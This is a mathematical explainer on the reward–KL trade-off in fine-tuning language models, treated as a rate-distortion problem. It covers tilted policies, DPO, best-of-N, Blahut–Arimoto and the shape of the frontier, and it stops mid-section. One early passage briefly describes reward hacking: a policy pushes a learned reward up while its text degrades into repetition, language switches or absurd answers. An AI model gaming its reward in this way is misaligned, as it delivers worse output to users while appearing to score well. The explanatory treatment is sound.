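# The reward–divergence trade-off in fine-tuning as a rate-distortion problem

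## What is traded when a model is fine-tuned towards a reward?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that can already predict text, to change how it responds. One common kind trains the model towards a higher reward, which is a numerical score for responses. This raises the average reward but also moves the model away from its starting point, so developers have to decide how much movement to accept for a given gain in reward. For a fixed reward and starting model, each amount of movement has a highest average reward that any method can reach. These values form a curve called the frontier. It has the same mathematics as the rate-distortion function of lossy compression, which gives the least information needed to describe a source within a given average error. The frontier allows different methods to be compared on a common scale. It is also relevant to the safety question of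 whether two models close to it must behave alike, including in their faults.

### Policies, rewards and divergence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to each prompt x, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference policy, π0, is the model before it is fine-tuned towards a reward. It has usually already been trained to imitate good example answers, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes.

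A reward r(x, y) assigns a number to each response y to a prompt x. Sometimes a program can compute it, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. When quality depends on human judgement, developers collect people's comparisons between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people chose. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y1 to y2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). A response that scores one point higher is then preferred 73% of the time. Since these probabilities depend only on differences in score, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change them.

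The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ],

the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After fine-tuning, A has 0.9 and B has 0.1. The divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or 0.368 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance".

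Larger divergences are easier to picture for a policy that always gives the same response. If the reference gives that response with probability 1 in 1,000, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. A probability of about 1 in 22,000 corresponds to 10 nats. If the policy sometimes gives a response that the reference never gives, the divergence is infinite.

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the log-ratio. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of one term per token, so a divergence of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training code typically applies the penalty token by token and the reward at the end of the response.

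### Why developers limit the movement

The first reason to limit divergence is that a reward model is reliable only near the data that trained it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human choices among four candidate texts. They penalised KL divergence partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. Beyond that range, the learned score, a proxy for what people want, can rise while the text gets worse. Lambert (2025) gives examples of this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in an absurd answer.

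The reference policy also has abilities that the reward does not cover. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had people judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. There is also some evidence that divergence tracks the loss of older skills. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of earlier tasks correlated strongly with divergence (R² = 0.96). Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π0‖π), on prompts from the new task.

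Another reason for the penalty would hold even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite work that found losses of fluency and diversity on tasks from translation to code generation. They grant that there is a case for needing only one good output, as in translation, but reply that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. Someone who wants diversity could also write it into the reward, in which case the penalty is a stopgap until someone manages to specify such a reward.

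According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used the penalty in 2026, but many long runs that train models to reason, such as Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped it. The rewards in those runs were harder to exploit, and removing the penalty lets the policy explore further. Models trained without the penalty still diverge from the model they started as, and one can still measure by how much.

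### Two forms of the objective

In its penalised form, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − λ·KL(π‖π0).

The penalty λ (many papers write β) is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. It is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling both does not change the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have variance 1 under the reference policy and set λ to 0.1 for summaries of news articles. With these settings, another nat of divergence was worthwhile only if it increased the reward by at least a tenth of a standard deviation.

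The constrained form maximises E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ, where Δ is a fixed KL budget. This is the natural form for comparing methods because it holds their divergence from π0 equal. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same λ sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted λ during training to reach a target KL of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

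### The best policy and the price of missing it

The penalised problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

π_λ(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/λ), a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z(x), the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy, makes the probabilities sum to one.

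To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = λ log(π_λ/π0) + λ log Z. Then substitute this into the objective for any policy π:

E_π[r] − λ·KL(π‖π0)

= E_π[ λ log(π_λ/π0) + λ log Z − λ log(π/π0) ]

= λ log Z − λ·E_π[ log(π/π_λ) ]

= λ log Z − λ·KL(π‖π_λ).

The reference policy cancels between the two logarithms, and Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π_λ is the unique optimum, with value λ log Z, and every other policy has a shortfall of exactly

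ε = λ·KL(π‖π_λ).

The identity extends to many prompts by averaging both sides over them. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses it to express a gap in the objective as a distance between a learned policy and the optimal one.

KL(π‖π0) measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which the objective penalizes, and KL(π‖π_λ) measures how far it still is from the optimum. The two-response example shows both. Let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, and let λ = 1/log 9 ≈ 0.455, so that the factor exp(r/λ) is 9 for A and 1 for B. Then Z = 0.5·9 + 0.5·1 = 5, and the tilted policy gives A a probability of 4.5/5 = 0.9.

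| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL from π0 | Penalised objective | Shortfall ε | KL from π_λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.232 | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.082 | 0.663 | 0.070 | 0.154 |
| 0.9 (tilted) | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.732 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.048 | 0.105 |

In every row the shortfall is 0.455 times the last column. The policy that always answers A has the highest reward but still misses the optimum, because its last 0.1 of reward adds 0.325 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.148 at 0.455 per nat.

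The tilted policies also solve the constrained problem. When λ is very large, π_λ is almost the reference policy and its divergence is close to zero. As λ falls, probability moves to responses with higher rewards and the divergence rises continuously. (Its derivative with respect to 1/λ is the variance of the reward under π_λ, divided by λ, which is positive unless all the rewards are equal.) As λ approaches zero, the divergence approaches a limit at which only the highest-reward responses remain, in the same proportions as under the reference policy. Every budget Δ between zero and that limit therefore has exactly one λ at which KL(π_λ‖π0) = Δ. No other policy can earn more reward within the same budget, because it would have a higher penalised objective than π_λ, which the identity rules out. Above the limit, which is 0.693 nats in the example, a larger budget does not increase the reward.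 Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that each budget has a unique optimum, which is a tilted policy with divergence equal to Δ. They set the budget separately for each prompt, whereas a single λ for all prompts fixes only the average divergence and allows more of it on prompts where the same divergence gains more reward.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z is an average over all possible responses, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as requiring a lot of computation to estimate. Ziegler and colleagues approximated the tilted policy by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/λ), but this was impractical at large divergences. The formula also gives the optimum over all distributions, which a particular network may be unable to reproduce with any setting of its weights. As Kang notes, tilting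 only reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce. If all rewards lie between −B and B, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2B/λ).

Korbak and colleagues read the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) acts as the likelihood, and Z normalises their product as in Bayes' theorem. Maximising the penalised objective is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution one can represent. This reading is useful mainly because it separates two kinds of error. Developers may pick a bad target, because the reward misses what they care about, or they may approximate a good target badly. The shortfall ε measures only the second kind.

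### Four methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a new model from a reference policy, a set of prompts and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to raise the penalised objective.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a reference policy, a value of λ, and pairs of responses in which a human preferred one to the other. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the rearranged formula r = λ log(π_λ/π0) + λ log Z into the Bradley–Terry model, where log Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. This leaves a classification loss on the policy itself, so DPO produces a new model without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

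For each prompt, best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy π0 and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It changes no weights, but it takes extra compute every time the model is used. The procedure still defines a distribution over responses, so we can measure its divergence from π0 as we would for any other policy.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the offline version, the student trains on text the teacher has generated. In the on-policy version, as Lambert describes it, the student generates the text and is trained using the teacher's probabilities for each token. In this basic form, the loss contains no reward, so reward affects the student only through what the teacher has already learned from it.

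## In what sense is this a rate-distortion problem?

Lossy compression also involves a trade-off. Image and audio formats save space by allowing errors, and a smaller file is usually a less faithful copy. In the standard model, a source produces symbols x independently from a distribution P. An encoder turns a string of n symbols into an index, and a decoder turns the index into a reproduction, with one symbol y for each x. A distortion function d(x, y) ≥ 0 measures the error in each symbol. The rate is the length of the index per source symbol, in nats or bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Merhav (2010), in *A statistical–mechanical view on source coding*, defines the rate-distortion function R(D) as the lowest rate at which some encoder and decoder can keep the average distortion per symbol at or below D for long enough strings.

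For independent symbols, Shannon showed that this limit is a minimum over conditional distributions π(y|x):

R(D) = min I(X;Y) subject to E[d(X, Y)] ≤ D.

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_Y(y)), where π_Y(y) is the average of π(y|x) over x. It is zero when y does not depend on x, and it grows as y reveals more about x.

Suppose a source produces fair coin flips, and distortion is 1 for a wrong flip and 0 for a right one. A perfect copy needs log 2, or 0.693, nats per flip. If one flip in ten may be wrong, the rate falls to 0.368 nats. The policy in the earlier two-response example, which moved from 50% to 90% on response A, had the same divergence from its reference. The two figures agree because both come from the same minimisation, although showing this in general requires a less familiar version of Shannon's function.

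### A codebook that someone else chose

In Shannon's formula the designer may choose any overall distribution of reproductions. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts from a reference policy that already exists. Compression theory has a function for this situation too. Suppose the encoder and decoder share a codebook, a list of candidate reproductions drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may not be the best one for the source. Dembo and Kontoyiannis (2002), in *Source Coding, Large Deviations, and Approximate Pattern Matching*, show that the rate is then

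R(P,Q,D) = min KL(W‖P×Q),

where W ranges over joint distributions of x and y in which x has distribution P and the expected distortion is at most D. P×Q is the distribution in which x comes from P and y comes from Q independently.

Any such W can be written as P(x)π(y|x). The factor P(x) then cancels inside the logarithm, so

KL(W‖P×Q) = E_P[ KL(π(·|x)‖Q) ].

This is the average divergence of a policy π from a reference Q that gives the same distribution of responses to every prompt. Let the distortion be how far a response's reward falls below the highest possible reward, d = r_max − r. The expected distortion is then below D when the expected reward is above r_max − D, so R(P,Q,D) is the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can reach that expected reward. The frontier gives the highest expected reward at each divergence, so it is the same curve with the axes swapped.

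| Compression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Source symbol x | Prompt |
| Reproduction y | Response |
| Codebook distribution Q | Reference policy π0 |
| Distortion d | Negative reward, shifted to be at least zero |
| Rate | KL divergence from the reference |
| Slope of the rate against distortion | −1/λ |

The minimizing joint distribution weights each y by Q(y)·exp(−d/λ), which is the tilted policy again. However, terminology varies between papers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses "distortion" for the KL divergence itself, because it measures how far sampling has distorted the original distribution. In that usage, drawing more samples increases distortion, whereas in the table it increases the rate and reduces distortion.

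Published work draws parts of this parallel. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) state in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that maximising reward under a limit on mutual information is equivalent to rate-distortion theory, but they let the reference policy change. Yang and colleagues remark that the tilted family also appears in source coding with a mismatched distribution. The match between a fixed reference policy and the codebook in R(P,Q,D) is deduced from the definitions above and is not a theorem in either paper.

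### Why Shannon's own function is the wrong match

The two functions differ by a term that matters a great deal in fine-tuning. Inserting π_Y into the log-ratio gives log(π/Q) = log(π/π_Y) + log(π_Y/Q), and taking averages gives

E_P[ KL(π(·|x)‖Q) ] = I(X;Y) + KL(π_Y‖Q).

The mutual information measures how much the responses vary with the prompt, and KL(π_Y‖Q) measures how far the overall mix of responses has moved from the reference. If fine-tuning makes a model more formal in the same way on every prompt, that change appears only in KL(π_Y‖Q), which Shannon's function does not include.

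The two-response example can be extended to show this. Suppose that some prompts call for A and the rest for B, with reward 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one. The reference gives each response half the time whatever the prompt, and the tilted policy gives the right one 90% of the time. Its divergence is 0.368 nats for any mix of prompts, but the two parts change:

| Prompts that call for A | I(X;Y) | KL(π_Y‖Q) | Total | Shannon's R(0.1) |
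|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.175 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |

When every prompt calls for A, a compression scheme doesn't need to send anything, because the decoder can always output A. But the fine-tuned model's divergence from its reference is still 0.368 nats.

Harrison (2007), in *The Generalized Asymptotic Equipartition Property*, states that Shannon's function R(D) is the minimum of R(P,Q,D) over all codebook distributions Q, so it is a lower bound on the divergence that fine-tuning needs. Dembo and Kontoyiannis also give an upper bound on that divergence, R(D) + KL(Q*‖Q), where Q* is the best codebook distribution. In the 80% case, Q* gives A a probability of 0.875, and the upper bound is 0.492 nats, compared with a true value of 0.368 nats.

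Poorly matched codebooks have made practical compression less efficient. According to Dembo and Kontoyiannis, several early lossy versions of the Lempel–Ziv algorithm searched a database with the same distribution as the source. The best reproductions usually have a different distribution from the source, so the rate was typically well above Shannon's limit. The direction of the mismatch also matters. For a Gaussian source with variance 2 and a permitted squared error of 1, the best codebook is Gaussian with variance 1 and needs 0.5 bits per symbol. Dembo and Kontoyiannis's formula gives 0.52 bits if the codebook's variance is 1.5 and 0.56 if it is 0.5, so in this example a codebook that is too narrow needs more bits than one that is too wide by the same amount.

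Merhav adds that the best Q generally changes with D. Shannon's curve may therefore use a different codebook at each point, whereas a developer measures every budget from the same reference policy. (Merhav's verbal definition of the fixed-Q function also requires the reproductions to have overall distribution Q. The formula that follows it does not impose this requirement and agrees with R(P,Q,D).)

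### A reference that has read the prompt

The reference Q(y) used so far does not depend on the prompt, but a useful language model's does. Replacing Q(y) with π0(y|x) does not change the form of the minimisation, because the tilted policy already treats each prompt separately. For one prompt, the task is to find, among the distributions whose expected reward is at least some target ρ, the one closest to π0(·|x) in KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that information theorists call this an information projection.

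Each prompt then becomes a separate problem in large deviations, the theory of how quickly the probabilities of unusual averages shrink as the sample grows. If we draw m independent responses to one prompt from the reference, and ρ is above the reference's average reward, the chance that the responses average a reward of at least ρ falls roughly as exp(−mK). Here K is the smallest divergence from the reference at which a policy can have an expected reward of ρ. In the two-response example, the chance that at least 90 of 100 responses are A is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The estimate exp(−36.8) is 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, about seven times too large. The theory predicts the rate of exponential decay, and the remaining factor affects that rate less and less as m grows. The divergence of a tilted policy thus measures how unlikely the reference is to match that policy's average reward by chance.

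When the reference depends on the prompt, a decoder that has π0(·|x) must already know x, so the encoder doesn't need to describe the prompt. The divergence instead measures the preference among responses that the reward defines and the reference lacks.

Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, study the cases in between. They train agents alongside a default policy, which serves as the reference but receives only part of the agent's input. For example, a simulated walker's default policy may receive the state of its body but not the location of its goal, so it learns to walk in general. They show that the divergence from this default policy is at least as large as the mutual information between the hidden input and the action, given the visible input. If nothing is hidden, that mutual information is zero and all of the divergence comes from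 the change in behaviour.

### What happens if the reference may change too

A developer might also update the reference during training. The result depends on the reference's inputs. If they include the whole prompt, the best update copies the current policy. The penalty then drops to zero, the next round tilts from the new starting point, and repeated rounds push the policy towards the highest-reward responses. Galashov and colleagues withhold information from the default policy partly to stop it from becoming a copy of the agent.

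If the reference cannot see the prompt at all, the best update is the policy's overall distribution π_Y. This makes KL(π_Y‖Q) zero and leaves only the mutual information, which is Shannon's problem. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves it by alternating two steps:

1. Tilt: set π(y|x) proportional to Q(y)·exp(r(x, y)/λ).
2. Refit: set Q(y) to the average of π(y|x) over prompts.

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in 1972. It alternates between finding the best π for the current Q and the best Q for the current π, so neither step can lower the penalised objective. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that a version for sequential decisions, with the estimated values of later states held fixed, converges to an optimal policy. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/M after M rounds if the reward is bounded and the initial policy gives every action some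 probability.

In the example where 80% of prompts call for A, refitting the reference with λ fixed at 0.455 raises its probability of A from 0.5 to 0.74, then to 0.818 and 0.847, approaching 0.875. The final policy is right on 98% of the prompts that call for A but on only 56% of those that call for B. Its average reward is still 0.9, and its divergence from the new reference is only 0.175 nats. Its divergence from the original reference is 0.492 nats, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary tilted policy with the same reward. The refitted solution is optimal for compression, but it lies off the original frontier and does worse than the ordinary policy on the rarer prompts.

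Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, an undated technical note, proposes a fine-tuning procedure based on these ideas. It starts from the difficulty of sampling from a tilted policy. One method, rejection sampling, draws texts from the model until one is accepted. Each text is accepted with probability exp(β(R − R*)), where R is its reward, R* is the best possible reward, and β is 1/λ. With β = 10, a text one point below the best has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of acceptance, so sampling from a strongly tilted policy can take a very long time.

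The proposed remedy is to tilt in small steps. The developer replaces β with a much smaller value α, collects N accepted texts, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats with the updated model. With α = 0.1, the same text has a 90% chance of acceptance. The procedure stops once all N texts in a round would also pass the test with the target value β.

If each round of fine-tuning fitted its target perfectly, t rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(tαR) and then normalise them. The result would be a tilted policy on the original frontier, with λ = 1/(tα). Its position there depends on the number of rounds, and tα need not equal β when the procedure stops. Without the stopping rule, the model would keep moving towards the highest-reward texts, because here the reference copies the policy. Real fine-tuning on a finite sample would add errors at every round.

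The note also identifies a problem with tilting whole texts. In use, a person supplies the prompt, and people do not choose prompts in proportion to the reward they lead to, so training on high-reward texts biases the model. The note begins to address this using "memory-constrained agents", but it is unfinished and ends with an objective whose mutual-information term is blank. It reports no experiments.

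### What the nats count

The rate has a concrete meaning in compression with a random codebook, a long list of strings drawn from Q that the encoder and decoder share. The encoder finds the first string on the list within distortion D of the source string and sends its position. As Harrison explains, a random string of length n matches with probability about exp(−n·R(P,Q,D)). The encoder therefore searches roughly exp(n·R(P,Q,D)) entries, and sending the position takes about n·R(P,Q,D) nats.

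Best-of-N has a similar structure. The N responses drawn from the reference policy form a random codebook, the reward model serves as the encoder by selecting an entry, and specifying the position of that entry takes at most log N nats. The divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is also at most log N. A response can be returned only if it is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N·π0(y|x). The log-ratio is therefore at most log N for every response, and so is its average, which is the divergence. A bound of 10 nats corresponds to an N of about 22,000. The compression encoder stops at the first entry that is good enough, but best-of-N examines all N and takes the best. Under certain assumptions about long responses, the two approaches lead to the same limit.

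This argument covers one way of choosing a response, but relative entropy coding, also called channel simulation, gives the divergence a meaning for any policy. A sender wants to give a receiver a random sample from π. Both have the same list of random samples from π0, for example because they run the same model with the same random seed. The sender picks an entry from the list so that the result has exactly the distribution π, and then sends the entry's position.

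*Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (Hill, Alajaji and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest general bounds so far for the case where the shared samples come from the overall distribution π_Y. The message needs at least I(X;Y) bits, and the paper's code needs at most I(X;Y) + log₂(I(X;Y) + 1) + 2.45 bits. The method is ordinary rejection sampling with a shorter encoding of the accepted sample's position. A simple code for the position needs about log₂ M bits, where M is a bound on the ratio of the two probabilities, and this can be much more than the mutual information. But the receiver also has the shared samples and can work out which of them the sender was likely to accept, so the sender can give those positions shorter codes.

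When the shared samples come from a fixed reference, the KL divergence replaces the mutual information, and the overhead is again a logarithmic term plus a small constant. A policy 10 nats from its reference has a divergence of 14.4 bits. Someone who has the reference model but not the fine-tuned one could receive a sampled response from the fine-tuned model in roughly 20 to 25 bits, even if the response is several pages long.

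One such scheme, A* coding, closely resembles best-of-N. As Flamich and Wells (2024) describe it in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, the sender adds random noise to the log-ratio log(π/π0) of each shared sample and picks the sample with the highest total. If π is the tilted policy, the log-ratio is r/λ minus a constant, so the sender picks the response with the highest noisy reward. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution and decreases from each sample to the next, so the search can eventually stop. With independent Gumbel noise on a fixed number of samples, the rule becomes soft best-of-N, which picks each sample with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). As the number of samples grows, its output distribution approaches the tilted policy.

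Finding a short message can require examining many samples. Flamich and Wells report that, for a broad class of exact schemes, the sender must examine at least as many samples on average as the largest value of π/π0. That value can be enormous even when the divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is small. They also prove that, for approximate sampling, examining 2^((K + 1.53)/ε) samples is enough to keep every event's probability within ε of its value under π, where K is the divergence in bits. For a divergence of 2 bits and ε = 0.1, that is about 40 billion samples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the divergence alone is a poor guide to the computation needed to produce a sample.

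### Where the analogy stops

Fine-tuning a model does not involve transmitting anything. The user already has the prompt and receives the full response, so no channel forces the divergence to stay below Δ. The developer chooses this budget for reasons such as the unreliability of the reward model, and could drop the penalty without violating any information-theoretic limit. In compression, by contrast, no code can beat the rate-distortion limit.

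Compression also relies on long strings of independent symbols whose errors add up. The chance that a random codeword matches is close to exp(−n·R(P,Q,D)) only because averages over many symbols are predictable. Treating the tokens of a response as the symbols would require a reward that is a sum over tokens. Yang and colleagues assume this, along with independent tokens, to study long responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax the independence. In their model, each state depends on the one before, as in a Markov chain, and the reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs. They point out that repetition penalties and some methods of steering text during generation use local rewards of this kind. But the quality of a response is not always a sum over its parts, because one wrong step can ruin a proof and a single sentence can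 make a helpful answer dangerous. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also uses an additive reward but concedes that real rewards will "almost certainly not be additive".

Treating whole prompts as the symbols avoids this problem, since the average reward over prompts is additive by definition. However, a compression encoder can choose one codeword for thousands of symbols and balance a large error on one symbol against small errors on others. A deployed model answers each prompt separately, usually with a single response, so random variation does not average out over a long block. R(P,Q,D) still gives the exact minimum divergence for a given expected reward, because that calculation holds for a single prompt and any bounded reward. But the random-codebook picture is only approximate for a single prompt, and the expected reward does not guarantee the quality of any one answer.

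## What is the best reward any method can reach at a given divergence?

The tilted policies solve the constrained problem, so their rewards and divergences trace out the frontier. Both quantities come from a single function. Let β = 1/λ be the strength of the tilt, and let ψ(β) = log E_π0[exp(βr)], which is log Z seen as a function of β. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves that for small budgets the highest expected reward within a budget Δ is

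ψ′(β), where β solves βψ′(β) − ψ(β) = Δ.

Here ψ′(β) is the expected reward of the tilted policy, and βψ′(β) − ψ(β) is its KL divergence from the reference. The earlier argument from the penalised objective extends the formula to every KL budget below the limit at which the policy produces only the highest-reward responses.

Lam asked how wrong a simulation could be (about the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, for example) if the true probabilities lay within a given KL divergence of the assumed ones. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review the same maximisation in statistics, control theory and economics, where an imagined adversary picks, from the distributions near a model, the one that gives a decision the highest expected loss. If we replace the loss with a reward, we get the fine-tuning problem, so much of what follows about the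 frontier was known before RLHF.

### The shape of the curve

The frontier never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does. It is also concave, so each extra nat adds no more reward than the one before. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two policies answers, where each is the best at its own budget. The expected reward of this mixture is exactly halfway between theirs, and its divergence is at most halfway between the two budgets because KL divergence is convex. The best policy at the halfway budget does at least as well as the mixture, so the curve cannot dip below the straight line between the two points.

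The slope of the curve is λ. A small increase dβ in the tilt raises the expected reward by ψ″(β)·dβ, where ψ″(β) is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, and raises the divergence by βψ″(β)·dβ. The ratio of these increases is 1/β, which equals λ. Where λ = 0.1, for example, increasing the divergence by 0.01 nats raises the expected reward by about 0.001.

Close to the reference policy λ is very large, so the curve starts out vertical. Lam gives its form there:

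highest reward = E_π0[r] + √(2·Var(r)·Δ) + (κ₃ / (3·Var(r)))·Δ + smaller terms.

Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, and κ₃ is the average cube of the reward's deviation from its mean, which is positive when a few responses score far above the rest. The square root appears because a weak tilt raises the reward by about β·Var(r) and the divergence by about β²·Var(r)/2 nats. A divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gain of about 0.14 standard deviations of reward, and doubling a small gain takes about four times the divergence.

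At the other end, *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) shows that the curve becomes flat when the budget reaches −log of the probability that the reference assigns to the best outcomes. For a language model, this budget is usually much larger than those used in fine-tuning. If the highest-scoring response has 200 tokens and the reference gives each a probability of 0.6, the curve flattens at about 102 nats. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats.

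*Measuring Model Risk* also covers the case where the reward has such heavy tails that the average of exp(r/λ) is infinite for every λ. Any budget above zero then allows an unlimited expected reward. This can't happen with texts of limited length, because they have a highest score.

For a reward with a normal distribution, the square root is exact at every budget. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses have variance σ². Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/λ) moves its mean up by σ²/λ and leaves its variance the same. The gain is therefore σ²/λ and the divergence is σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

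gain = √(2σ²Δ).

The best reward rises by one standard deviation at half a nat, two at 2 nats, and four at 8 nats. The slope of this curve is σ/√(2Δ), which matches the multiplier that *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, derives for the corresponding worst-case problem. The curve never stops rising because a normally distributed reward has no maximum.

### A frontier with three responses

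*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares sampling methods on a small example whose frontier we can calculate by hand. The reference policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the best response is the rarest. Under the reference policy, the reward has a mean of 0.086 and a variance of 0.0318.

To find the point for λ = 0.25, multiply each probability by exp(4r). This gives 0.800, 0.385 and 1.329, which add up to Z = 2.514. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.318, 0.153 and 0.529, for an expected reward of 0.464. The divergence is 0.464/0.25 − log 2.514, or 0.933 nats. Other values of λ give the rest of the curve:

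| λ | Probability of best response | Expected reward | Gain | KL from π0 (nats) | √(2·Var(r)·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.095 |
| 0.25 | 0.529 | 0.464 | 0.378 | 0.933 | 0.244 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.812 | 0.727 | 2.910 | 0.430 |
| Limit as λ → 0 | 1 | 0.820 | 0.734 | 2.996 | 0.437 |

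When λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward rises by 0.258 and the divergence by 0.792 nats. The reward therefore rises by 0.33 per nat on average, which lies between the two values of λ, as expected.

The last column shows how accurate the square-root estimate is. At 0.024 nats it gives 0.039 and the true gain is 0.044, a difference that Lam's κ₃ term almost exactly accounts for. At 0.933 nats the square root is too low by a third, and adding the κ₃ term makes the estimate too high (0.435). The true curve lies above the square root here because the reward is skewed, with one rare response far better than the others. In the earlier two-response example, the square root is instead too high, predicting a gain of 0.429 at 0.368 nats when the tilted policy gains only 0.4. So √(2·Var(r)·Δ) approximates the frontier at small divergences but is not an upper bound on it.

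### The gain as a sum of two divergences

At Apple, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived another exact expression for the gain, in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They start from the rearranged formula r = λ log(π_λ/π0) + λ log Z. It holds for every response, so we can average it under either policy:

E_πλ[r] = λ·KL(π_λ‖π0) + λ log Z

E_π0[r] = −λ·KL(π0‖π_λ) + λ log Z.

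Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gain = λ·[ KL(π_λ‖π0) + KL(π0‖π_λ) ].

The bracketed sum of the KL divergences in both directions is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-response example at λ = 0.25, the two divergences are 0.933 and 0.579 nats, and a quarter of their sum is 0.378, as in the table.

In the penalised objective, the first term, 0.233, is the penalty for the tilted policy's divergence. The second, 0.145, is the shortfall ε of the reference policy.

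Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this expression as an advance on earlier work, which described the gain in terms of the square root of the KL divergence. They cite Mroueh and Nitsure's proof of a square-root upper bound for sub-Gaussian rewards. The new expression is exact and doesn't require that assumption, but it doesn't give the gain as a function of the budget alone, because λ and the second divergence both depend on how the reference policy's rewards are distributed. For a normally distributed reward, the two divergences are equal and the expression reduces to √(2σ²Δ). For any reward, they are nearly equal when the budget is small, so the gain is still approximately proportional to the square root of the budget. Lam's formula describes the same curve as the new expression.

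### The gain as a covariance

The Jeffreys expression contains averages under the tilted policy, which nobody can easily sample. A second theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues removes this obstacle. For any score r′,

E_πλ[r′] − E_π0[r′] = Cov_π0( r′, exp(r/λ)/Z ).
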